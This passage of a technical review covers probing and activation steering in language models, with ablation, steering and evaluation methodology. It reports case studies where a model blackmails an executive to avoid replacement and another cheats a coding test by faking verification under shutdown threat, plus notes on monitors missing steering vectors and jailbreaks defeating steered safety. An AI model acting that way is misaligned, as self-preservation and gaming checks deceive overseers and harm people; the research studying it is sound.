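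Jiang tested this on small models trained for tasks such as parity (tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, a retrained probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked. Jiang then removed one direction after another, retraining the probe each time, until the probe did no better than guessing or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed.

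On parity and a task about permutations, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. Testing only a single direction would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the models hardly used this information. However, results varied widely between training runs. In one run, linear probes could no longer recover the parity, but the model still solved the task.

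With two classes, removing the difference of means from the hidden states leaves the classes with equal means, so a retrained logistic regression can't separate them, as in the earlier study of reasoning types. The information can still remain in a nonlinear form or in the hidden states of other tokens.

Later layers can also restore what an ablation removes. Attention can copy the information back from earlier tokens that the program didn't edit, and other parts of the model can compute it again. A developer can check for this by applying probes to later layers after the ablation. Removing the direction at every layer and token makes the information harder to restore, but does more damage to the model. *Many Are My Names* prefers steering to ablation partly because ablating one feature understates its role when several features contribute to the same behaviour.

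An intervention should change the intended property and leave others alone. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) measure the first requirement as completeness and the second as selectivity (which differs from the selectivity measured with control tasks). They combine the two in a harmonic mean, so an edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

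To change "is" to "are" without a probe, their own method moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". This ties the edit to the model's output, but it only works for behaviours the developer can express as a choice between particular words.

### Directions that detect and steer but fail at removal

In April 2026, a researcher compared all three tests for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The directions came from either a difference of means or a logistic regression. Steering worked with all of them, and its effect grew with strength. Removal failed in half of the published cases:

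| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Failed: refusals rose by 3 points | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | Failed |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The researcher reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data for every direction, but the table lists 0.49 for Mistral's difference-of-means direction. If 0.49 is right, that direction didn't detect refusal either.

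The researcher attributes the failures of the difference of means to confounds. For example, if replies within each class vary greatly in formality, and formality also correlates with the label, the difference of means points partly towards formality. Removing that direction would remove mostly formality and leave much of the signal the model uses.

A whitening diagnostic tests for this. It removes the direction of greatest within-class variation, whitens the hidden states, recomputes the difference of means and measures the cosine between the new direction and the original. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference of means was (1, 1) and the second axis was noisy. The diagnostic would drop that axis and leave (1, 0), whose cosine with the original is 0.71.

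Removing the plain difference worked in both Llama cases, where the cosine was at least 0.92, but failed in Gemma, where it was 0.54, and Mistral, where it was 0.12. In Gemma, removing the whitened direction cut refusals by 17 percentage points. The researcher proposes using the plain difference if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the whitened direction otherwise, then accepting the chosen direction only if the confidence interval for the effect of removing it excludes zero. Across 22 cases, this procedure found a working direction in all 17 that had one and raised an alarm in the other five.

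That record is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure's last step is the removal test, which rules out any direction that fails it. The cosine only helps choose which direction to test. The researcher also set the 0.80 threshold on the same data, although any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices.

The explanation is also incomplete. Removing the difference of means makes the two classes' averages equal along every direction, including the one the model uses. Refusals could continue if the shared average lies on the refusing side, or if other tokens or later layers restore the signal.

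Refusal gave clearer results in the 2026 audit that exposed the prompt-tag probe. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing a random direction changed it by only 0.02. Many of the refusals therefore depended on this direction, though more than half remained.

Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 0.98, which was 0.34 to 0.50 above the random, orthogonal and wrong-layer controls. But subtracting it changed the rate by only 0.18, compared with 0.17 for the orthogonal control. Refusal didn't get the audit's strongest rating for sufficiency, because that rating requires a direction to beat its controls both when added and when subtracted. A developer who wants fewer refusals from this model should therefore try removing the direction before trying subtraction.

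### Probes that predict without controlling

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, described earlier, steering couldn't correct the errors that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes makes, after long reasoning, on medical questions it usually answers correctly. The probe was trained to tell these errors from other wrong answers. The main version of the steering changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points on 1,273 questions, with a 90% interval of −2.4 to +2.0. That interval is within the ±2.5 points that the paper treats as too small to matter.

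In the versions examined more closely, the steering changed 38% to 56% of answers, but not towards the correct ones. Weak steering alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. A programming error is also an unlikely explanation, because the same software could steer refusals.

Removing ten random directions instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, so the loss of accuracy was specific to the probe's direction. This fits the earlier explanation that the model also uses that direction for correct reasoning. The removal used a plain difference of means, although the paper also calls it LEACE.

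The probe's balanced accuracy was 62.3%, not the 71.6% reported in the abstract. The higher figure is ordinary accuracy, and always choosing the larger class would score 66.7% on that measure. The probe's weakness can't fully explain the poor steering results, though. Another probe separated these failures from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, but steering based on that distinction raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Subhnil and colleagues cite a similar result from two other models, in which steering along a correctness probe's direction didn't consistently raise accuracy.

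A small nonlinear network trained to move hidden states towards those of correct answers raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), so some of these failures may be correctable, but not with a fixed direction.

A direction that controls behaviour can still contain parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model judged statements true or false after being told to answer wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

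| Features removed | Answers that changed | Answers that changed, held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The held-out test ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The gap between the top two rows was much smaller in this test, so the original comparison probably overstates it. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and didn't make the model more accurate. The features therefore controlled a leaning towards "True" rather than honesty.

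Two case studies on small models found probes that could predict misconduct but not control it. In one, Gemma 3 12B played an AI assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. Given the same prompt each time, it blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted blackmail with an AUROC of about 0.74. Steering along the probe's direction only lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing the direction at all 48 layers cut blackmail to zero, but every reply was gibberish. Removing random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts.

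Steering worked much better when the researcher used a different direction, the difference between matched "desperate" and "calm" sentences, at layer 16. A push towards calm cut blackmail to 13%, and every reply stayed coherent. At twice that strength, blackmail fell to zero and 73% of replies stayed coherent, whereas random pushes of the same size made every reply incoherent.

The desperation direction and the probe's direction had very different effects, even though they were similar (with a cosine of about 0.75). The researcher used different layers and strengths for the two directions, which may explain part of the difference. The samples were also small. Pushing towards desperation raised the blackmail rate from 67% to 80%, only about two extra runs in 15.

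In the other case study, Gemma-2-2B had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could cheat by changing a setting so that its solution appeared verified, and it did so in 26% of runs. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised the cheating rate to 44%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 4%. The researcher then subtracted the directions of two probes trained on the model's replies, which changed the rate by less than about ten percentage points in five of six comparisons.

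The choice of direction seems to matter more than whether it is added or subtracted. The researcher suggests that adding vectors works and subtracting probe directions doesn't, but subtracting another vector, based on stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, reduced cheating in most settings.

With 30 to 50 replies per condition, each comparison was uncertain by about ±20 to 25 percentage points, so a moderate effect in one setting could have gone unnoticed. The probes may also have learned features of particular scenarios. Related probes that read the prompt had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within a scenario but close to 0.5 on scenarios left out of training.

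### Steering where decoders find nothing

The reverse also happens. A function vector is the average hidden state for prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, minus the average for prompts without examples. Adding it can make the model perform the task without examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested such vectors on 12 tasks in six models. It looked for the correct answer inside the unsteered model using a "logit lens", which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the hidden states of earlier layers.

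In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded even though the lens didn't recover the answer at any layer. Success meant more than 10% accuracy, and a lens prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens. For example, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B gave 88.0% accuracy, while the lens recovered the answer at most 5.6% of the time. The lens recovered the answer but steering failed in only three combinations.

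Part of this gap comes from the limits of the lens. A small nonlinear probe, checked against a control task, recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. None of the decoders Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

These decoders tested for the answer, such as "Paris", but the function vector seems to encode the instruction to name a capital. A probe trained to recognise the task might have detected it. A monitor that searches the middle layers for an unwanted answer can therefore miss a vector that will produce that answer.

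### Reading with one direction and steering with another

Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench, the benchmark mentioned in the first section, to test detection and steering on the same 500 concepts. In Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a language model rated each steered reply for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score combines these ratings on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages for two Gemma-2 models were:

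| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three methods detected concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differed by a factor of more than five. The sparse-autoencoder features were far worse than the linear probe at detection but better at steering. A single direction can do both reasonably well if its training loss covers both tasks, as ReFT-r1's does.

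The linear probe may have scored low on steering partly because of the strengths used. Wu and colleagues scaled each push by the direction's highest score on test data, so directions with small scores received small pushes. Fan and colleagues also found that probe vectors needed much greater strengths.

A probe can also guide a successful correction without supplying the steering direction. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list that paired names with actions, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. When a model chose the wrong action, a probe could often still read the right one from its hidden state. Their repair method works as follows:

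1. The probe predicts the action that belongs to the name.
2. If this matches the model's answer, the program does nothing.
3. Otherwise, it takes the average hidden state for the probe's action and subtracts the average for the model's action.
4. It pushes the current state along that difference, by half the state's length, and runs the remaining layers again.

The method doesn't need the correct answer, and it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of errors. However, the probe's mistakes made 3% to 36% of originally correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

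Ravulapalli and colleagues also replaced the probe's prediction with the correct action to find out what limited the repair. This fixed 18% to 100% of errors, depending on the model. In the model with the 18% result, even a perfect probe could have fixed few errors, because steering at that layer rarely changed the answer.

In a separate replication with a fixed layer, the method repaired 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four other small models. The task is also unusually favourable because the correct answer is always in the prompt, whereas the model in the medical study had to reason its way to the answer.

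### Which uses need causal evidence

A monitor that only raises an alarm has to predict the behaviour reliably, but its probe's direction doesn't have to control the behaviour, because the monitor never changes the hidden state. In the medical study, for example, a related probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the test questions, but declining to answer the 40% that it rated least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The OpenAI and Anthropic systems described earlier also use probes to trigger further checks, so they don't depend on steering along the probe's direction.

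| Use of the probe | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Raise an alarm or start a second check | Recall and false positive rate on new data |
| Trigger an edit along a separate vector | The same rates with steering switched on, and a sufficiency test of that vector |
| Steer along the probe's own direction | A sufficiency test of that direction against the three controls |
| Suppress the behaviour by removing the direction | Ablation with a confidence interval, and a check that the text stays coherent |
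| Claim that the model relies on the information | Removal of every direction from which a retrained probe can read it, compared with equally many random directions, and probes at later layers |

Causal evidence can still be useful for an alarm. Users may learn to evade a probe that detects only typical wording. If the model needs the probe's direction to produce the behaviour, it should be harder for users to evade the probe and still get the behaviour. But passing an ablation test doesn't guarantee high recall. In the refusal audit, the model still refused 47% of the time without the refusal direction, so a monitor that read only that direction might miss many refusals.

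## Measuring what steering did to the output

Subtracting αw from a hidden state h lowers the probe's score by α‖w‖², because w·(h − αw) = w·h − α‖w‖². For the earlier example probe with w = (3, 4), α = 0.4 lowers every score by 10, even if the reply doesn't change. A lower score therefore shows only that the program did the subtraction, so developers have to judge success on the generated text.

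Running the finished text through an unsteered copy of the model and applying the probe to that copy removes this arithmetic effect, but the probe's own errors remain. In one experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions where the user states a wrong answer. The reward favoured correct answers and penalised both a language-model judge's rating of how far the reply deferred to the user and the hidden state's projection onto a sycophancy direction. The projection fell by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, while the judge's rating fell by only 1.7 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. When the new replies were run through the original model, the projection was still 2.01 lower than before, so the model had mostly learned to write text that lowered the projection but barely changed the judge's rating.

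Adding that direction during generation had raised judged sycophancy from 4 to 90, so it had passed a sufficiency test. The judge's rating isn't definitive either. When the reward penalised only that rating, it fell by 4 to 7 points while the projection rose slightly. These effects are small and come from training one model rather than steering it, but they show that two measures of sycophancy can diverge on the same replies.

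### What to measure

| Outcome | Common measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Share of replies that show it | Effects that appear in multiple-choice answers but not in free text |
| Fluency | Perplexity or a judge's rating | Repetitive text, which can have low perplexity |
| General capability | Accuracy on exams and maths problems | Skills outside the chosen tests |
| Prompts that needed no steering | Share of ordinary replies that change, and whether they get worse | Unusual prompts on which the gate opens by mistake |
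| Related behaviours | Rates of similar behaviours that should stay the same | Changes that appear only under attack or in another language |

Perplexity can refer to two different things. The steered model's perplexity on fixed text, such as Wikipedia, measures how much steering has damaged its predictions. The perplexity of its replies, calculated with another model, measures how predictable they are.

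Multiple-choice tests are convenient, but their results don't always carry over to free text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the strengths with multiple-choice questions, then had a judge rate free-text replies for three of the behaviours from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
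|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. For hallucination, steering either way made the replies slightly worse.

These averages leave out some failures because Raj excluded any prompt where at least one of the three replies was still running after 4,096 tokens. All the exclusions were in Llama 3.1, where steering against refusal produced a reply that ran past this limit on 7 of 24 prompts. Developers should count such replies as failures, because users would see them.

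### The trade-off curve

Each steering strength gives one point on a graph of behaviour change against cost, and the points together form a trade-off curve. A comparison at a single point can favour either of two methods if their curves cross, as in this invented example:

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Toxic replies, method A | Toxic replies, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4% | 5% |
| 3 points | 3.5% | 2% |

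In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a PCA direction scored higher than contrastive activation addition in the main table for seven emotions, although its average trade-off curve was well below the other method's. The table used the best strength for each emotion, and PCA's best strength varied more from one emotion to the next. A developer who needs one strength for all emotions would get a result closer to the curve. Raising the quality threshold from 75 to 90 out of 100 cut the reported gains of both PCA and contrastive activation addition by more than 90 percentage points, and those of the paper's own method by 64.

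Averaging results over several thresholds makes them depend less on any single one. Fereidouni and colleagues repeated their selection under 15 different limits on perplexity and exam accuracy. The average toxicity for GAPS was 0.57%, close to the 0.48% under their main limits.

The steering strength, like a probe's settings, needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. Raj considered only strengths for which the lower confidence bounds on three exams stayed within a permitted loss, and picked the one with the largest effect on behaviour. Raj then fixed that strength and tested it on new questions. The study covered 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction.

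| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The effects on behaviour held up almost perfectly, so most failures under the tightest limit came from the exams. Raj acknowledges that many of these failures could be noise. Suppose steering does no net harm but flips 4% of 1,500 answers between right and wrong. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy is then about ±1 point, so its lower bound falls below −1 point about half the time. If the three exams were independent, a harmless steering strength would pass all of them only about one time in eight.

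A steering strength can also pass the test and still harm skills the test doesn't measure. At strengths chosen to limit the loss on the test to three points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems not used in the selection, fell by 10 points on average. With only 64 problems per test, the fall was clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

### Safety that disappears under attack

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three ways that steering can avoid side effects. Steering has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviours, and robust specificity if it also preserves those behaviours under unusual or hostile prompts.

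Their test case was overrefusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods to make four models answer more of these requests. The training data included refusals of harmful requests, so the models would keep refusing those. They chose the strength that best separated the two kinds of request on validation data, then tested each outcome on 500 queries. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 cases.

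The table shows the unsteered score for each model, followed by the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84; +4 to +10 | 97; −10 to +1 | 55; −30 to −19 |
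| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84; +4 to +10 | 88; −3 to +5 | 60; −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68; +16 to +32 | 95; −8 to +1 | 92; −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63; +9 to +18 | 92; +4 | 60; −16 to −10 |

Steering mostly preserved unrelated abilities, though one method cut Qwen's accuracy on the MMLU exam by 29 points. Safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method when harmful requests used jailbreaks. It usually changed little on plain harmful requests, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop.

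Leaving the refusals out of the training data gave similar results, so including them evidently didn't solve the problem. Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make the hidden states of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, and that steering then encourages the model to answer. Their evidence is a plot of two principal components, which is suggestive but leaves out most of the hidden state. If they are right, a gate trained on plain requests could also misclassify disguised harmful requests as harmless and open for them.

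The study covers one behaviour in fairly small models. Its 2,500 jailbreak cases use only 25 different jailbreaks, so the size of the loss is less certain than it would be with 2,500 independent cases.

### Effects on related behaviours

Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes neighbouring behaviours too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge rate every reply for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points.

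Steering one behaviour can change another, and the effect can differ depending on which of the two is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector is applied. A vector with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction may still change refusals.

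Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering. They estimated how a push would affect a later layer and applied a probe for each behaviour there. For the largest predicted effects, the forecasts were right about the direction 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts are accurate enough to help decide which behaviours to check first, but not to replace the checks.

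For sycophancy, the main danger is that steering also suppresses honest agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this by steering sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise separately. For each, they divided the change in the target behaviour by the larger of the changes in the other two. Averaged over layers, this selectivity ratio ranged from 17 to 23 across the three behaviours in Qwen3-30B, and from 7 to 37 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering remained selective after they removed the other two behaviours' directions from each steering vector.

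However, the models became more sycophantic in these tests. The researchers had kept only questions to which the model clearly knew the answer, so sycophantic agreement started near 0% and could barely decrease. On a harder test, with questions that invite misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered that rate by 4.5 percentage points and lowered genuine agreement by 0.2 points.

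The ratio for this test, 25.7, overstates how cleanly the two behaviours were separated because its denominator is close to zero, as with the separation ratios of probes. Genuine agreement also occurred in only 5.8% of replies, so it had little room to fall. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%, a ratio of roughly three. The evidence supports the claim that the behaviours can be steered separately, but the reduction in sycophancy on realistic questions was small.

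### Errors by the judge

Most studies use a language model, a trained classifier or a fixed rule to label the replies. The share of labels on which two scorers agree can be misleading, because two scorers who both say "harmless" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared its language-model judge with two other scorers on tens of thousands of replies:

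| Compared with the judge | Share flagged by judge and other scorer | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for harmful replies | 10.0% and 11.5% | 94.9% | 80.8% | 0.74 |
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 46.3% and 34.4% | 85.2% | 51.2% | 0.70 |

The two levels of agreement are ten points apart, but the kappas are nearly equal. The rule found 12 percentage points fewer refusals than the judge, a larger gap than many steering effects. Based on these figures, only the judge counted the reply as a refusal in about nine in ten disagreements. A rule that looks for "I cannot help" misses refusals that are worded differently, so steering that only changes the wording could seem to reduce refusals.

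Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is very rare. Suppose two people rate 100 replies and each marks one as incoherent, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the replies, yet κ is about −0.01. This problem arose between the human raters in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026). The paper's judge matched the human raters on 97% of topic labels and 99% of sentiment labels, but on only 73% of fluency ratings. Strong steering tends to damage fluency, so fluency needs more human checking than the other measures.

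A useful standard for an automatic judge is how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), κ was 0.71 between the judge and human raters, and 0.76 among the humans. For steered text, Fan and colleagues had three people check 600 replies and found a κ of 0.83 with the automatic labels.

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. The two judges that Ong and colleagues compared had a rank correlation of 0.93, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that steering studies often use one model both to generate text and to grade it. In the paper's own check, one person rated 50 outputs, which is too few to find rare errors.

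A toxicity classifier can also miss the same kinds of toxicity as the probe. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) notes that the classifier Detoxify was trained mostly on explicit toxicity, and therefore adds a second classifier for stereotypes and other implicit forms. If a probe was also trained on explicit examples, both it and Detoxify would miss veiled insults, and the steered model would appear less toxic than it is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a detoxified model had a perfect safety score on prompts that test explicit toxicity and 98.5% on prompts for implicit hate speech.

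Judge errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a judge has recall r and false positive rate f, and the true rate is π, the measured rate is:

measured rate = rπ + f(1 − π)

If a classifier catches 90% of bad outputs (r = 0.90) and wrongly flags 2% of good ones (f = 0.02), true rates of 6.5% and 3.5% would be measured as 7.7% and 5.1%, and a model that never misbehaved would be measured at 2%. Such errors can make a relative reduction look much smaller than it is. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) used a classifier that agreed with humans on 96% of English replies. By the classifier's count, editing the model cut unsafe replies from 84 to 7, a factor of 12. By the human count, they fell from 88 to 3, a factor of 29.

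A developer can solve the formula for π to correct the measured rate, but only if r and f are the same for steered and unsteered text. Steering changes style, which may change r and f, so human raters should check both kinds of text without knowing which is which. *CausalDetox* (2026) hid the name of the system from its raters, shuffled the outputs and asked for separate ratings of toxicity and fluency.

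### Sampling error

Suppose 6.5% of 500 unsteered replies and 3.5% of 500 steered replies are toxic. If all replies are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(0.065 × 0.935/500 + 0.035 × 0.965/500) ≈ 0.0138

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the gap is 3.0 percentage points, plus or minus 2.7. Steering might have nearly halved toxicity or barely changed it. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 3,600 replies in each condition.

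Several replies to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of replies to different prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues measured almost exactly these two rates, without steering and with DSAS, on ten continuations of each of 500 prompts. If m replies to each of n prompts have a correlation of ρ within a prompt, they are worth this many independent replies:

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

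With ρ = 0.2, the 5,000 replies give about as much information as 1,790 independent ones, and the margin is ±1.4 points. It would be ±0.9 if all the replies were independent and ±2.7 if all ten replies to a prompt always had the same label. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually narrows the interval if the analysis compares the conditions prompt by prompt. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts accounts for both the correlation between replies to the same prompt and the pairing of prompts across conditions.

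Testing many outcomes also produces false alarms. With 15 independent measures and no real side effects, there is a 54% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. A developer should therefore name the main outcome in advance and correct the others for the number of tests.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A test of steering should also compare it with a plain instruction and with fine-tuning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of working a given concept into replies, using 15 measures on two Gemma-2 models. On both models, any activation method that had a stronger effect than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects on average.

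The next table shows results for the smaller model, as changes on scales from 0 to 2. The prompts are in English except in the last column, which covers Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. LoRA is the fine-tuning baseline. A-PSR combines learned directions with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
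|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect, so steering can be worth using when a prompt doesn't have enough effect. The difference of means did worse than the prompt on every measure. A linear probe's direction improved the combined score by less than 0.1, too little for the published table to include it. The comparison may slightly favour steering, because Yang and colleagues chose each steering method's strength using the English evaluation prompts, and prompting has no such setting to tune.

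It is easy to prompt a model to mention a concept, so these results may not carry over to suppressing a habit such as flattery. The task, which follows AxBench, also puts concepts into replies where they don't belong, so every method was bound to make replies somewhat less relevant. A developer of a probe-driven loop should compare it, on the behaviour they want to control, with an instruction in every prompt and with a model fine-tuned on the probe's training examples.

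### What a report should contain

- The exact model, layer, steering vector and strength, with the size of the push as a share of the typical hidden state's length. Raj uses this share to compare strengths across layers and models.
- The gate's threshold, and how many tokens and replies it changed on both target and ordinary prompts.
- The rate of the behaviour in generated text with and without steering, the number of prompts and of replies per prompt, and a confidence interval that accounts for repeated prompts.
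- The whole trade-off curve, the rule for choosing the final strength, and results for that strength on new data.
- Fluency and capability, including at least one test that played no part in choosing the strength.
- Related behaviours that should stay the same, on ordinary prompts and on adversarial ones.
- The judge's instructions or rule, and its recall and false positive rate against blind human labels on both steered and unsteered text.
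- Results for a prompt instruction, a fine-tuned model and a random gate on the same test prompts.
- The number of endless, incoherent or excluded replies, and a random sample of full outputs.
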